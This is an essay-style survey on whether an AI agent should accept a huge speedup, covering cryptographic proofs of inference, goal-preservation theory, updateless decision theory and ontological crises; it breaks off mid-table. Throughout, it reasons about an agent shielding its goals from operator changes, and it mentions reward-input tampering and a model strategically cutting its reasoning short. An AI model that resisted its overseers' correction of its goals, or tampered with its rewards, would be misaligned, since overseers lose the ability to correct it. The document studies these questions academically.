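Proofs of this kind were impractical for large computations until recently. In November 2025, *DiFR* cited a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a language model with 7 billion parameters. A year later, Solberg's system proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, which costs 6.4 cents at public prices. For runs of different sizes through this model, the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the overhead of FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, at 71 to 93 times the time a standard installation needs to process the same text.

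Other systems prove that an ordinary program was run correctly. In *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) tested two of these systems on 58 programs. On one system, the median proof took 3.83 seconds and the longest about 35 minutes, while ordinary execution typically takes milliseconds. Proofs quickly became faster and cheaper in the most competitive application, which is proving that blocks of transactions on the Ethereum network follow its rules. Ethproofs (2025), which tracks these proofs, reports that during 2025 the average time fell from 16 minutes 44 seconds to 15.9 seconds, and the average cost from $1.69 to under 4 cents. The forum post *Scaling the L1 to Gigagas with Real-Time Proving* describes about 160 graphics processors producing such proofs, which a cheap hobbyist computer can check in milliseconds.

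If Solberg's ratio held for a much longer run, a machine that had to think and prove within the same minute could do about two weeks of thinking instead of nearly two years. It could also think for the full minute and then spend another 41 to 50 minutes on the proof. Either way, the speedup would still be large.

Spot checks are much faster than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to a record of the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals selected parts, whereas a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. But spot checks are better at catching a provider that skips or changes steps throughout the run than one that changes only a few. At the default settings of Song's own system, which also relies on sampling, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. That may be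 acceptable to a customer worried about paying for a large model and getting a small one. A few altered steps might change an agent's goals, so the agent has more reason to use a full proof.

### What the proof establishes

Solberg's proofs cover the model, the prompt, the output, the source of randomness and the rule for when to stop. If the operator adds hidden text before the prompt, the proof is about a different input and the verifier rejects it. The verifier needs a short fingerprint of the model to compare with the proof, and it must not get this from the operator, who could supply a different model's fingerprint.

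The agent would therefore have to take a fingerprint of its program and starting state before the speedup, and store it where the operator could not change it. It would also have to compare the state it is about to receive with the one in the proof before the new state takes effect, because an altered agent might not carry out the check honestly. Either a paused copy of the slow agent or a separate device could make the comparison.

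A back door like Thompson's in the fast machine would now do little harm, since a run that deviated from the agent's program would not produce a valid proof. The agent has to trust only the verifier and whatever the verifier runs on, but even that is not trivial. Solberg notes that Anthropic has a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the code that implements it.

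A valid proof also doesn't rule out a flaw in the program it refers to. The systems Gassmann and colleagues tested prove runs of the compiled binary, not of the source code. If Thompson's compiler had produced the login program, these systems could give a valid proof that it had accepted the secret password.

The same goes for bad reasoning. The agent that comes back certain of an answer but is right only 55 per cent of the time could have a valid proof for every wrong answer, if that is how its own program behaves. Song explicitly says that a proof does not cover two failures of this sort, in which the operator has done nothing wrong: a model strategically cutting its own reasoning short, and an outside tool supplying false information.

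The running example shows how much such a proof could be worth. Suppose the operator will tamper with the agent's goals with probability 0.15, and an honest run would change them anyway with probability 0.1, which makes an honest run worth 7, as before. Without a proof, accepting is worth 0.15 × (−20) + 0.85 × 7 = 2.95, so the agent should abstain and get 6. If it can get a proof without losing any utility, it can discard a tampered run and abstain, so accepting is worth 0.15 × 6 + 0.85 × 7 = 6.85. But if an honest run would change its goals with probability 0.2, that run is worth only 4. Accepting is then worth 4.3 even with a proof, so the agent should refuse.

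### Answers that carry their own check

For some questions, the agent does not need to trust the machine. If the machine returns 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, the agent can confirm the answer with one multiplication, however the machine found it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to its start. Such a route can be very hard to find, but anyone can check it by following it.

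Mathematical proofs can be like this too, if someone writes them in a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of the theorem took months of work to verify, whereas a computer can check a formalised version automatically. If the answer to the yes-or-no question in the running example has such a proof, the agent could keep the proof and discard everything else its accelerated self brings back. It would then get its 10 units without exposing its goals to the speedup.

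Many results can't be checked by inspecting them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues mention volunteers whose computers scan radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A volunteer who reports a signal can point to it, but a report of "no signal" looks the same whether or not the computer did the search. The volunteer can solve this problem by supplying a proof that the computer ran the agreed search program on the agreed recording and found nothing.

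A proof of the run would not settle a change of view about what matters. If the accelerated self concludes that the agent's goal was a mistake and that it should pursue another, the proof could show that the agent's program reached this verdict from the agent's starting state without interference. But the proof would be equally valid whether the agent had discovered something about its goal or had simply lost that goal.

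## 2003 to 2021: why an agent would keep its utility function

A proof of the run can show the agent that its own program did the thinking, but not whether that program will keep its goals over two years of thought. The usual reason to expect that it will is that an agent judges every act by its current goals, including acts that would change those goals. A later self with different goals would usually do less for the current ones, so the agent counts the change as a loss and tries to avoid it.

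The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, concluded that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would from then on work against what it originally wanted.

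*Will an AI's utility function change over time?* recounts a better-known illustration. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him value murder. If he took it, he would go on to kill people, and by his new values he would be right to. But he has to decide by his current values, which make those deaths terrible, so he refuses the pill.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's aim of keeping its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. An agent is more likely to achieve these goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them, whatever they are. The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more.

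An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom both mention an agent that deletes part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Bostrom adds that an agent might have goals about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

Further exceptions depend on how other agents respond. An agent that nobody trusts might gain by making promise-keeping a final goal, if others can verify the change. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes criminal systems that add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid incarceration. Haggstrom (2020) introduces a paper, written with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, that re-examines the theory for an AI that must interact with other agents. For instance, an agent facing blackmail could give itself an enormous disutility for ever giving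 in and convince potential blackmailers that the change was real.

In each of these cases, the agent has reason to make the change, given its present goals. The danger is that a speedup could change the agent in a way it would now reject.

### Motive and ability

Gandhi knows what the pill does and can refuse it, so the argument shows that an agent would refuse a change of goals that it recognised and could prevent, but not that it would recognise or be able to prevent every such change. Nick Land's version, in which the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent and may change his values unpredictably, is closer to the speedup. In the running example, the agent values coming back changed at −20 because it wants to keep its goals, so the calculation already includes that wish. The wish lowers *q*, the probability of coming back changed, only if the agent can act to make that outcome less likely.

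Omohundro warns that an agent modifying itself could subtly change its goals and then behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its future. He therefore expects agents to study themselves in detail and state their goals clearly before they change anything. Bostrom writes that the goals of digital copies of human minds could easily become corrupted during enhancement, depending on the procedure. He also suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. An agent that did not know its goals precisely would have trouble checking whether it still had them.

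If an agent's goals change despite its motive to protect them, the same motive will lead it to protect the wrong goals. If Omohundro's book lover adopted the arsonist's suggestion, it would have just as good a reason to guard its new goal of burning books. An agent whose goals shifted in the second month of a speedup would have a motive to preserve the new ones for the rest of the two years.

### The Gödel machine

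Requiring a proof before every change is one way to turn an agent's motive to keep its utility function into a safeguard. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The initial program has two parts. One acts in the world, and the other, the proof searcher, systematically tries out small programs that build proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe:

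- how the hardware gets from one state to the next;
- what computations and actions cost, and which inputs count as reward;
- what the machine knows about its environment, together with the rules of arithmetic and probability;
- the machine's initial state, including the program of the proof searcher itself;
- the utility function.

For each candidate rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof of a target theorem:

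*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*).

Here *u* is typically the reward the machine expects over the rest of its life, as measured by its present utility function. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine checks whether it still has time to switch at *t* and, if so, runs the rewrite.

Not switching means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of everything the searcher might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that taking the first provable improvement now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent, although the new program need not be the best one possible.

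The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. The murder pill would fail this test. Schmidhuber argues that the proof also covers later rewrites, because their effects are part of the utilities being compared. However, Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the new program would itself act on proofs.

Some speedups should be easy to approve. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. The machine might easily prove that this is worth the moment it takes to install, without calculating the utility of installing it or of carrying on without it. He also imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it should spend 10 years building faster hardware. If its reward were proportional to the computing it did, and it received none while building, the new hardware would need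 to be only about 11 per cent faster to break even, since 90 × 1.11 is about 100.

The theorem compares expected utilities, so the machine could accept some risk to its goals if it could prove that *q* was below the running example's threshold of 2/15. If it could prove only that *q* was below 0.2, it would abstain, and would miss a gain of 4 units if its goals were perfectly safe. Schmidhuber accepts this kind of loss. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Gödel's results imply that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

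False axioms are more dangerous than weak ones. Axioms can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the hardware, as they would be if somebody had hidden a back door like Thompson's in the fast machine. The agent could then validly prove that accepting the speedup was best and still lose its goals. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware is prone to error, and suggests a probabilistic version of his machine in which no theorem is certain. This handles faults whose probability the axioms describe correctly, but not a back door that the axioms leave out.

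### Estimating the value of more computing

An agent that cannot get a proof may still be able to make an estimate. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2014) asks how an AI system with limited computing resources should evaluate an increase in them. He proposes self-modelling agents, which model themselves as well as their environment. He also intends the framework to stop other agents from predicting the agent and to prevent inconsistencies between its utility function and its definition. Avoiding those inconsistencies helps preserve the designers' intentions as the agent evolves.

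Hibbard's question about resources is very close to the speedup offer, since a speedup only increases the agent's computing power. An agent with a model of itself could learn from smaller increases. If it had run for a minute each at two, ten and a hundred times its normal speed, and each time had answered more questions correctly and wanted the same things afterward, it would have some evidence about running a million times faster. But a minute at a hundred times normal speed gives it less than two hours of thinking, which could not reveal a drift in its goals that takes a year of thinking to develop.

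Hibbard discusses the difficulty of proving ethical properties of AI systems, and proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead. For a speedup, the agent would have to estimate *q* in particular, since it can't infer whether its goals will survive from the fact that more computing leads to better answers.

### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found conditions under which it fails. At each step, their agent chooses an act in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history of acts and observations. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is the best one according to that function.

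The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor less than 1. An agent that got 1 at every step would have a total utility of 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ).

In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

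- A hedonistic agent scores future events by the utility function it will have when they happen.
- An ignorant agent scores them by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its acts, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores them by its current utility function and takes into account that its new policy will choose the later acts.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and proper play brings an average of 0.6 per step. The agent then values keeping its goals at 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it used the bug, it would stop caring about its moves, and each move from the next step on would bring only 0.1 by the original utility function.

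In the table, *u* and π are the current utility function and policy, and *u*′ and π′ are the ones the act would put in place. E is the agent's expectation, *h* is the history including the act and the next observation, and V is the value of continuing from *h*, calculated by the same rule.

| Agent | Value of an act | Keeps its goals | Uses the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)] | 6 | 10 |
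| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*) + γV(*h*, π′)] | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 10, so it uses the bug. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might use it by accident. The realistic agent knows its present move will still be good but its later moves will not, so it values the change at 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 and refuses.

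Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function.

The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this flaw lowers the expected value of adopting the policy. Keeping the current policy would be strictly better, so an optimal agent would keep it. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues' result covers every optimal policy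 of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

1. The agent starts with an exactly optimal policy.
2. It knows how each modification would change its later behaviour.
3. Its utilities, and its beliefs about what it will observe, do not depend on the modifications themselves.
4. Nobody else modifies the agent.
5. Its total utility is a discounted sum of bounded amounts.

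Even then, the guarantee applies only to situations that the agent reaches by following its own policies. It also does not stop the agent from tampering with its inputs, for example by making the chess program report wins that never happened. A realistic agent also protects its utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning.

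The assumption of an optimal policy is the most restrictive one for an agent considering a speedup. An agent that already picks the best act in every situation has nothing to gain from more computation, so the theorem guarantees stable goals for an agent that has no use for a speedup. Learning also doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a policy already specifies how the agent will respond to every history. A program could therefore start pursuing something else after a year of thinking without ever modifying itself. Only the assumption that the policy is optimal by the original utility function rules this out.

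### How small errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep most of this model but let the agent make small errors. An agent is an ε-optimiser if the expected discounted utility of its choice is at most ε below that of the best choice. Suppose it meets this condition at the start and can then modify itself. Its expected loss from step *t* onwards, compared with the best it could do from there, is at most

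min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially with *t*, and the second is the largest possible loss. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ from the starting point. The initial choice is within ε of the best, so this amount cannot exceed ε, and δ cannot exceed ε/γ^(*t*−1).

An agent can come close to this bound. Suppose one act always brings a utility of 1 and the other 0, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The most an agent can get is then 100. If it adopts a series of policies that choose the good act for 917 steps and the bad one forever after, its loss measured from the start is 0.99^917 × 100, or just under 0.01, so it is an ε-optimiser. Measured from step 918, it loses all 100 units it could still have had. If it could not modify itself and its one policy stayed within ε of the best in every situation, its loss from any step onwards would be at most 0.01.

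Because the bound applies to an average over observations, a disaster can also come early if it is unlikely enough. With the same numbers, the agent could adopt a policy of acting well unless it makes an observation that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and always choosing the bad act after that. The expected loss is less than 0.01, but the agent loses 99 units if the observation occurs.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor. The table gives their upper bounds, with values for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. In the row on beliefs, ε is the largest error in the probability the agent assigns to any set of possible next observations.

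| Error | Most the agent can lose from step *t* onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice up to ε below the best | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 100 from step 918 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discount factor γ instead of the correct γ* | about (2γ*^*k* − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ^*k* = 1/2 | 83 out of 200, if γ* = 0.995 |

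The bound on an agent's losses grows with time only when the agent chooses imperfectly. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals will never choose a successor that is worse by those beliefs and goals, so self-modification adds nothing to its losses. If the agent makes no errors, the result of Everitt and colleagues follows as a special case, although Tětek and colleagues find that it holds with probability 1 rather than without exception.

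A loss that does not grow can still be large, as the row on beliefs shows. In one of the paper's constructions, the agent gets utility only until a signal first fails. It believes that each of two acts keeps the signal going with probability 0.99 per step. In fact, one act always keeps it going and the other does so with probability 0.98. An agent that always picks the worse act loses about two thirds of the attainable utility, even if it never modifies itself.

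These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not suggest that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human operator corrects it. They also point out that the agent never loses more than ε, judged from the start. If it cares so little about the distant future, it has not made a serious mistake by its own standards. The deterioration matters if the agent, or whoever built it, cares about the long run and uses discounting only to keep planning manageable.

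The effect of discounting on a speedup depends on whether the agent discounts by outside time or by its own steps. If it discounts by outside time, the bound is still close to ε after a speedup that lasts one minute. If it discounts by its own steps, at 0.99 per step, then after a thousand steps it gives almost no weight to what it will be like when the speedup ends. A choice within 0.01 of the best could then let it lose everything by the end of the speedup.

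The agent might try to allow for its own errors, but Tětek and colleagues note that its reasoning about them is subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about its errors more precisely would be more reluctant to modify itself. During a speedup, the agent could at least postpone changes to its program until late in the run, when the extra computation should have made its choices more accurate.

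## 2009 to 2024: agents that do better by not thinking further

An agent could be certain that a speedup would give it true beliefs and leave its goals unchanged, and still do better to refuse, because other agents may treat it differently depending on what it will know when it decides. Good's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that looking at the evidence does not affect the outcome.

### Paying for a reward that never came

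The standard example is counterfactual mugging. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest being, Omega, that predicts people's decisions perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin. In Demski's version, which uses smaller sums than Nesov's, Omega asks the agent for $10 on heads. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that goes by its updated credences refuses. Omega can foresee this, so the agent gets nothing if the coin lands tails. The agent would have signed a contract to pay before the toss, but in Nesov's setup it first hears of the game afterwards. It will also never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect by paying.

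If Omega predicts correctly with probability *a*, paying is worth 50*a* − 5 and refusing is worth 50 − 50*a*, so paying is the better policy whenever *a* is above 0.55.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which, unlike the result of a coin toss, an agent can work out by thinking. Omega now asks the agent for money if the digit is even, and pays the agent if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even.

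This can become a reason to refuse a speedup. Suppose the agent has one minute to say whether it will pay if the digit is even, and nobody has told it the digit. At its ordinary speed it cannot work out the digit in time, so its credence that the digit is even stays at 0.5, and it agrees to pay, expecting to gain $45. With a speedup, it finds the digit first. If the digit is even, agreeing would lose $10, so the agent refuses. If the digit is odd, Omega concludes that the agent would have refused on finding an even digit, and pays nothing. The faster agent gets nothing in either case, even though its beliefs are true, its goals are unchanged, and it chooses the best act given both.

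This depends on what Omega predicts. Suppose Omega predicts only whether the agent will in fact agree to pay. When the digit is odd, the accelerated agent knows that agreeing will cost it nothing, so it agrees and collects $100. When the digit is even, it refuses and loses nothing. The speedup would then raise its expected gain from $45 to $50. The knowledge hurts the agent only if Omega considers what the agent would do if an odd digit were even. Nesov suggests that Omega could do this by replacing the result of the calculation with the opposite answer in a copy of the agent's program, then running the copy.

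Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the discussion of Nesov's post that there is no objective fact about what a program would do if an odd digit were even. The answer would depend on how Omega did the editing. Anyone who knew Omega's method could rewrite their own program to get the reward, so no way of making decisions would be stable against every possible Omega.

Nesov's post also contains a version that avoids this problem. Omega picks a position in pi at random, and the agent's reward at an odd digit depends on what it does at positions where the digit really is even. Omega can therefore determine the reward without imagining false arithmetic. An agent that works out every digit and refuses at the even ones still gets nothing.

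*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes the case closest to a speedup. An AI has to write a program to play Omega's game for it. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks both are equally likely should take the bet, so it should write a program that pays even when the program has a proof that the digit is even. An agent considering a speedup is in much the same position, with its accelerated self in place of the program.

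That conclusion is hard to accept, because the program gives up money for the sake of the possibility that the digit is odd, even though by then that possibility may look as absurd to it as 2 + 2 = 5.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already proposed a theory on which the agent should pay, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output for a certain input, and it evaluates those consequences without first updating on that input. Informally, the agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before learning what it has learned.

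An updateless agent still uses observations. In one of Dai's examples, somebody draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and the agent has to give the probability that each ball will be red. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those left. The agent says 1/2 for the first ball and, if that is red, 4/9 for the second, just as an ordinary Bayesian would. The two kinds of agent can act differently when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another.

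Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately. Let π\* be the agent's policy, *o* an observation, *a* an act and *u* the agent's utility. The rule is

π\*(*o*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*).

UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E(*u* | π\* = π).

Both expectations use the agent's prior credences, the ones it had before observing anything.

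Demski gives a case in which UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 lead to different choices. Somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent knows that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it follows UDT 1.0 and has a credence of 0.9 that it presses red in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Pressing red then has an expected value of 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and pressing green has one of 0.1 × $10 = $1. The agent will press red whenever its credence that the other choice is red exceeds 2/3, and if it does so in both rounds, it gets $5. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and chooses green in both rounds, which earns it $10. If the two rounds looked identical to the agent, it would choose green under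 UDT 1.0 as well, because a single response would cover both.

UDT 1.1 is more demanding, since the agent has to choose a response to everything it might learn. An agent short of computing power must either do this badly at the start or leave some of the work for later. The prior is also a problem, because Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply credences about mathematical questions but left open how it should work.

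### Commitment races

Bargaining and threats are more common than games about digits of pi, and agents may act on predictions there too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to threats they believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver must then swerve or crash.

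Suppose going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 10, swerving while the other goes straight is worth 2, and a crash is worth −20. The other driver has already committed to going straight with probability *c*. Otherwise, that driver will find out the agent's plan before choosing. If the agent's plan is to learn about any commitment and respond to it, it gets 2 in both cases, because a driver who knows of this plan will commit. If the agent commits immediately without finding out, it can expect

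10(1 − *c*) + (−20)*c* = 10 − 30*c*.

This is more than 2 if *c* is below 4/15, or about 27 per cent. But if both drivers reason this way and commit, they crash.

Kokotajlo explains that whether an agent commits first, in the relevant sense, depends on which commitments it knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. It may learn about other agents' commitments by thinking about those agents, so a speedup could make it easier to threaten. If others expect it to spend two subjective years working out what they will do, they can make commitments now and rely on it to discover them and give in.

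Refusing to think can also be dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for a fair share, so years later each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to all-out war. More thought beforehand might have prevented this. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each has an incentive to commit early. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a serious problem. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

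### Deciding early how to use later thoughts

The agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which knowledge to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, other agents can take advantage of the dependence as before. Otherwise, the agent has in effect fixed its policy in advance. It therefore cannot get the full benefit both of responding to new information and of being known not to respond to it. It has to decide in advance which choices the information may affect, using the less informed beliefs it has at that point.

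The agent can still learn the digit, because a policy can tell its later self to use the digit when answering a mathematical question and to disregard it when dealing with Omega. An agent that reliably followed this policy could accept the speedup, answer the question correctly, and still have an expected gain of $45 from Omega. The difficulty is with situations that the agent did not foresee, or about which its early beliefs were badly wrong.

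In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski describes a way to build such an agent. A short first stage of reasoning chooses a policy, a program that takes the results of a much longer second stage and returns an action. The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard for the first stage to calculate, since paying is the better policy for an agent that does not know the digit.

Demski also applies the method to a problem in which the agent can think longer than its predictor. In a version with small sums, an open box holds $10, and the predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. If it does this first, it will take both boxes, since that always gets it $10 more than taking only the closed one. The predictor cannot follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can foresee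 this choice and leave the closed box empty, so the agent gets $10. If the agent's first stage of reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow, the agent can choose a policy of taking only the closed box and get $100.

There is no principled rule for how long the first stage should be. If it is long, the agent may work out facts it would have done better to ignore. If it is very short, the policy rests on poorly developed beliefs. An agent that had barely begun to think might give 2 + 2 = 5 a credence of 0.5, agree to pay Omega if the sum is 4, and lose $10 for nothing. Demski accepts that this is a real trade-off, and that an agent has to take more absurd possibilities seriously if it is to pay Omega over easier calculations. The method also locks in the policy, whereas Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier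 self.

A similar choice arises in bargaining. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) considers parties who want an AI to pursue a weighted combination of their goals. They could agree on the weights immediately, though the weights will probably look wrong once they understand the options better. They could also have the AI set the weights later by a fixed bargaining rule, which would let them use what it learns. Dai raises the third possibility that they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

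In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin allow an agent to reconsider its policy when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. The agent revises its prior to include the new possibility, then asks what it would have committed to under that prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* entry, last edited in May 2026, describes this as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

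One objection in the comments on Nesov's first post is that there might also be a being called No-mega, which gives $100 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 45(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 100*p*, so refusing is better if *p* is above 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An agent that had committed to paying without thinking of No-mega would still have to pay, however likely No-mega turned out to be. An open-minded agent could change its policy. Learning that the digit is even would not lead it to do so, because it had already considered that possibility when it committed.

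### When the speedup is still worth accepting

The argument for accepting a speedup included the premise that the later self will act well on its beliefs and its utility function. The agent that works out the digit and refuses to pay Omega satisfies this premise, but its earlier self can still expect to lose $45 by letting it think. The premise should therefore say that the later self will respond to what it learns in the way the agent's present policy prescribes. Demski similarly defines an agent as trusting a later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that self. An agent that expected to play Omega's game would want to modify a later self that was going to refuse to pay.

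The amendment makes no difference to a private question, where nobody else's behavior depends on what the agent would do with the answer. In the running example, the speedup still raises the agent's expected utility from 6 to 10, so an updateless agent has the same reason as any other to accept it. Secrecy can also remove the danger. If the other driver in Chicken does not suspect that the agent will learn about commitments, then learning about a commitment only helps, because the agent can swerve and get 2 instead of crashing and getting −20.

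Often the agent will not know whether a question is private. Suppose the question from the running example has probability *m* of being part of Omega's game, and treat a dollar as one unit of utility. If the later self would refuse to pay Omega, the agent gains 4 units from the speedup when the question is private and loses 45 when it is not. It should accept only if 4(1 − *m*) is greater than 45*m*, so *m* must be below 4/49, or about 8 per cent. If the later self would keep to the policy of paying, the agent can accept the speedup for any value of *m*.

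## 2011 to 2026: whether longer thinking changes what an agent wants

Wanting to keep its goals does not protect an agent from changes it doesn't notice, and longer thinking could cause such changes even if nobody tampered with the speedup. For instance, as the agent comes to understand the world better, it may become unsure what its goals refer to.

### Goals in an outdated model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how an agent's utility function can stop applying when the agent adopts a better model of the world. The function assigns numbers to the states of the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, so it has none for the states of a new model. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics,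 its new model may not include atoms.

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, which are the same in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the outside world. The inputs are only a proxy for that world, and the agent might manipulate them.

De Blanc's own approach translates the new model back into the old one. A rule φ maps each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The agent then values a new state at the expected utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

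To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second rule that goes from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair that makes the models match most closely. Starting from either model, the agent should be able to translate a state into the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the first model predicts. A state and its translation should also look the same to the agent's senses. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimizes the total.

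The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Its goal becomes the fifth cell if it matches the ends of the corridor it believed in to the ends of the real one, but stays the fourth cell if it counts steps from the left.

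De Blanc's measure rules out matching cells by counting from the left. That translation treats the new fourth cell as the old right end. An agent in that cell is certain to see that it is at neither end, but the translation gives this observation a probability of 0, so the mismatch is infinite. The best translation found in ten runs of the search matched the ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The agent should therefore go to the right end, as most people would expect.

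The answer is less clear if the agent's original goal was to stand in the second cell. Two translations fit equally well because the corridor is symmetrical. One treats the new middle cell as the old second cell, and its mirror image treats it as the old third cell. The table shows the utility of each new cell under the different translations.

| Old goal | Translation | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
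|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
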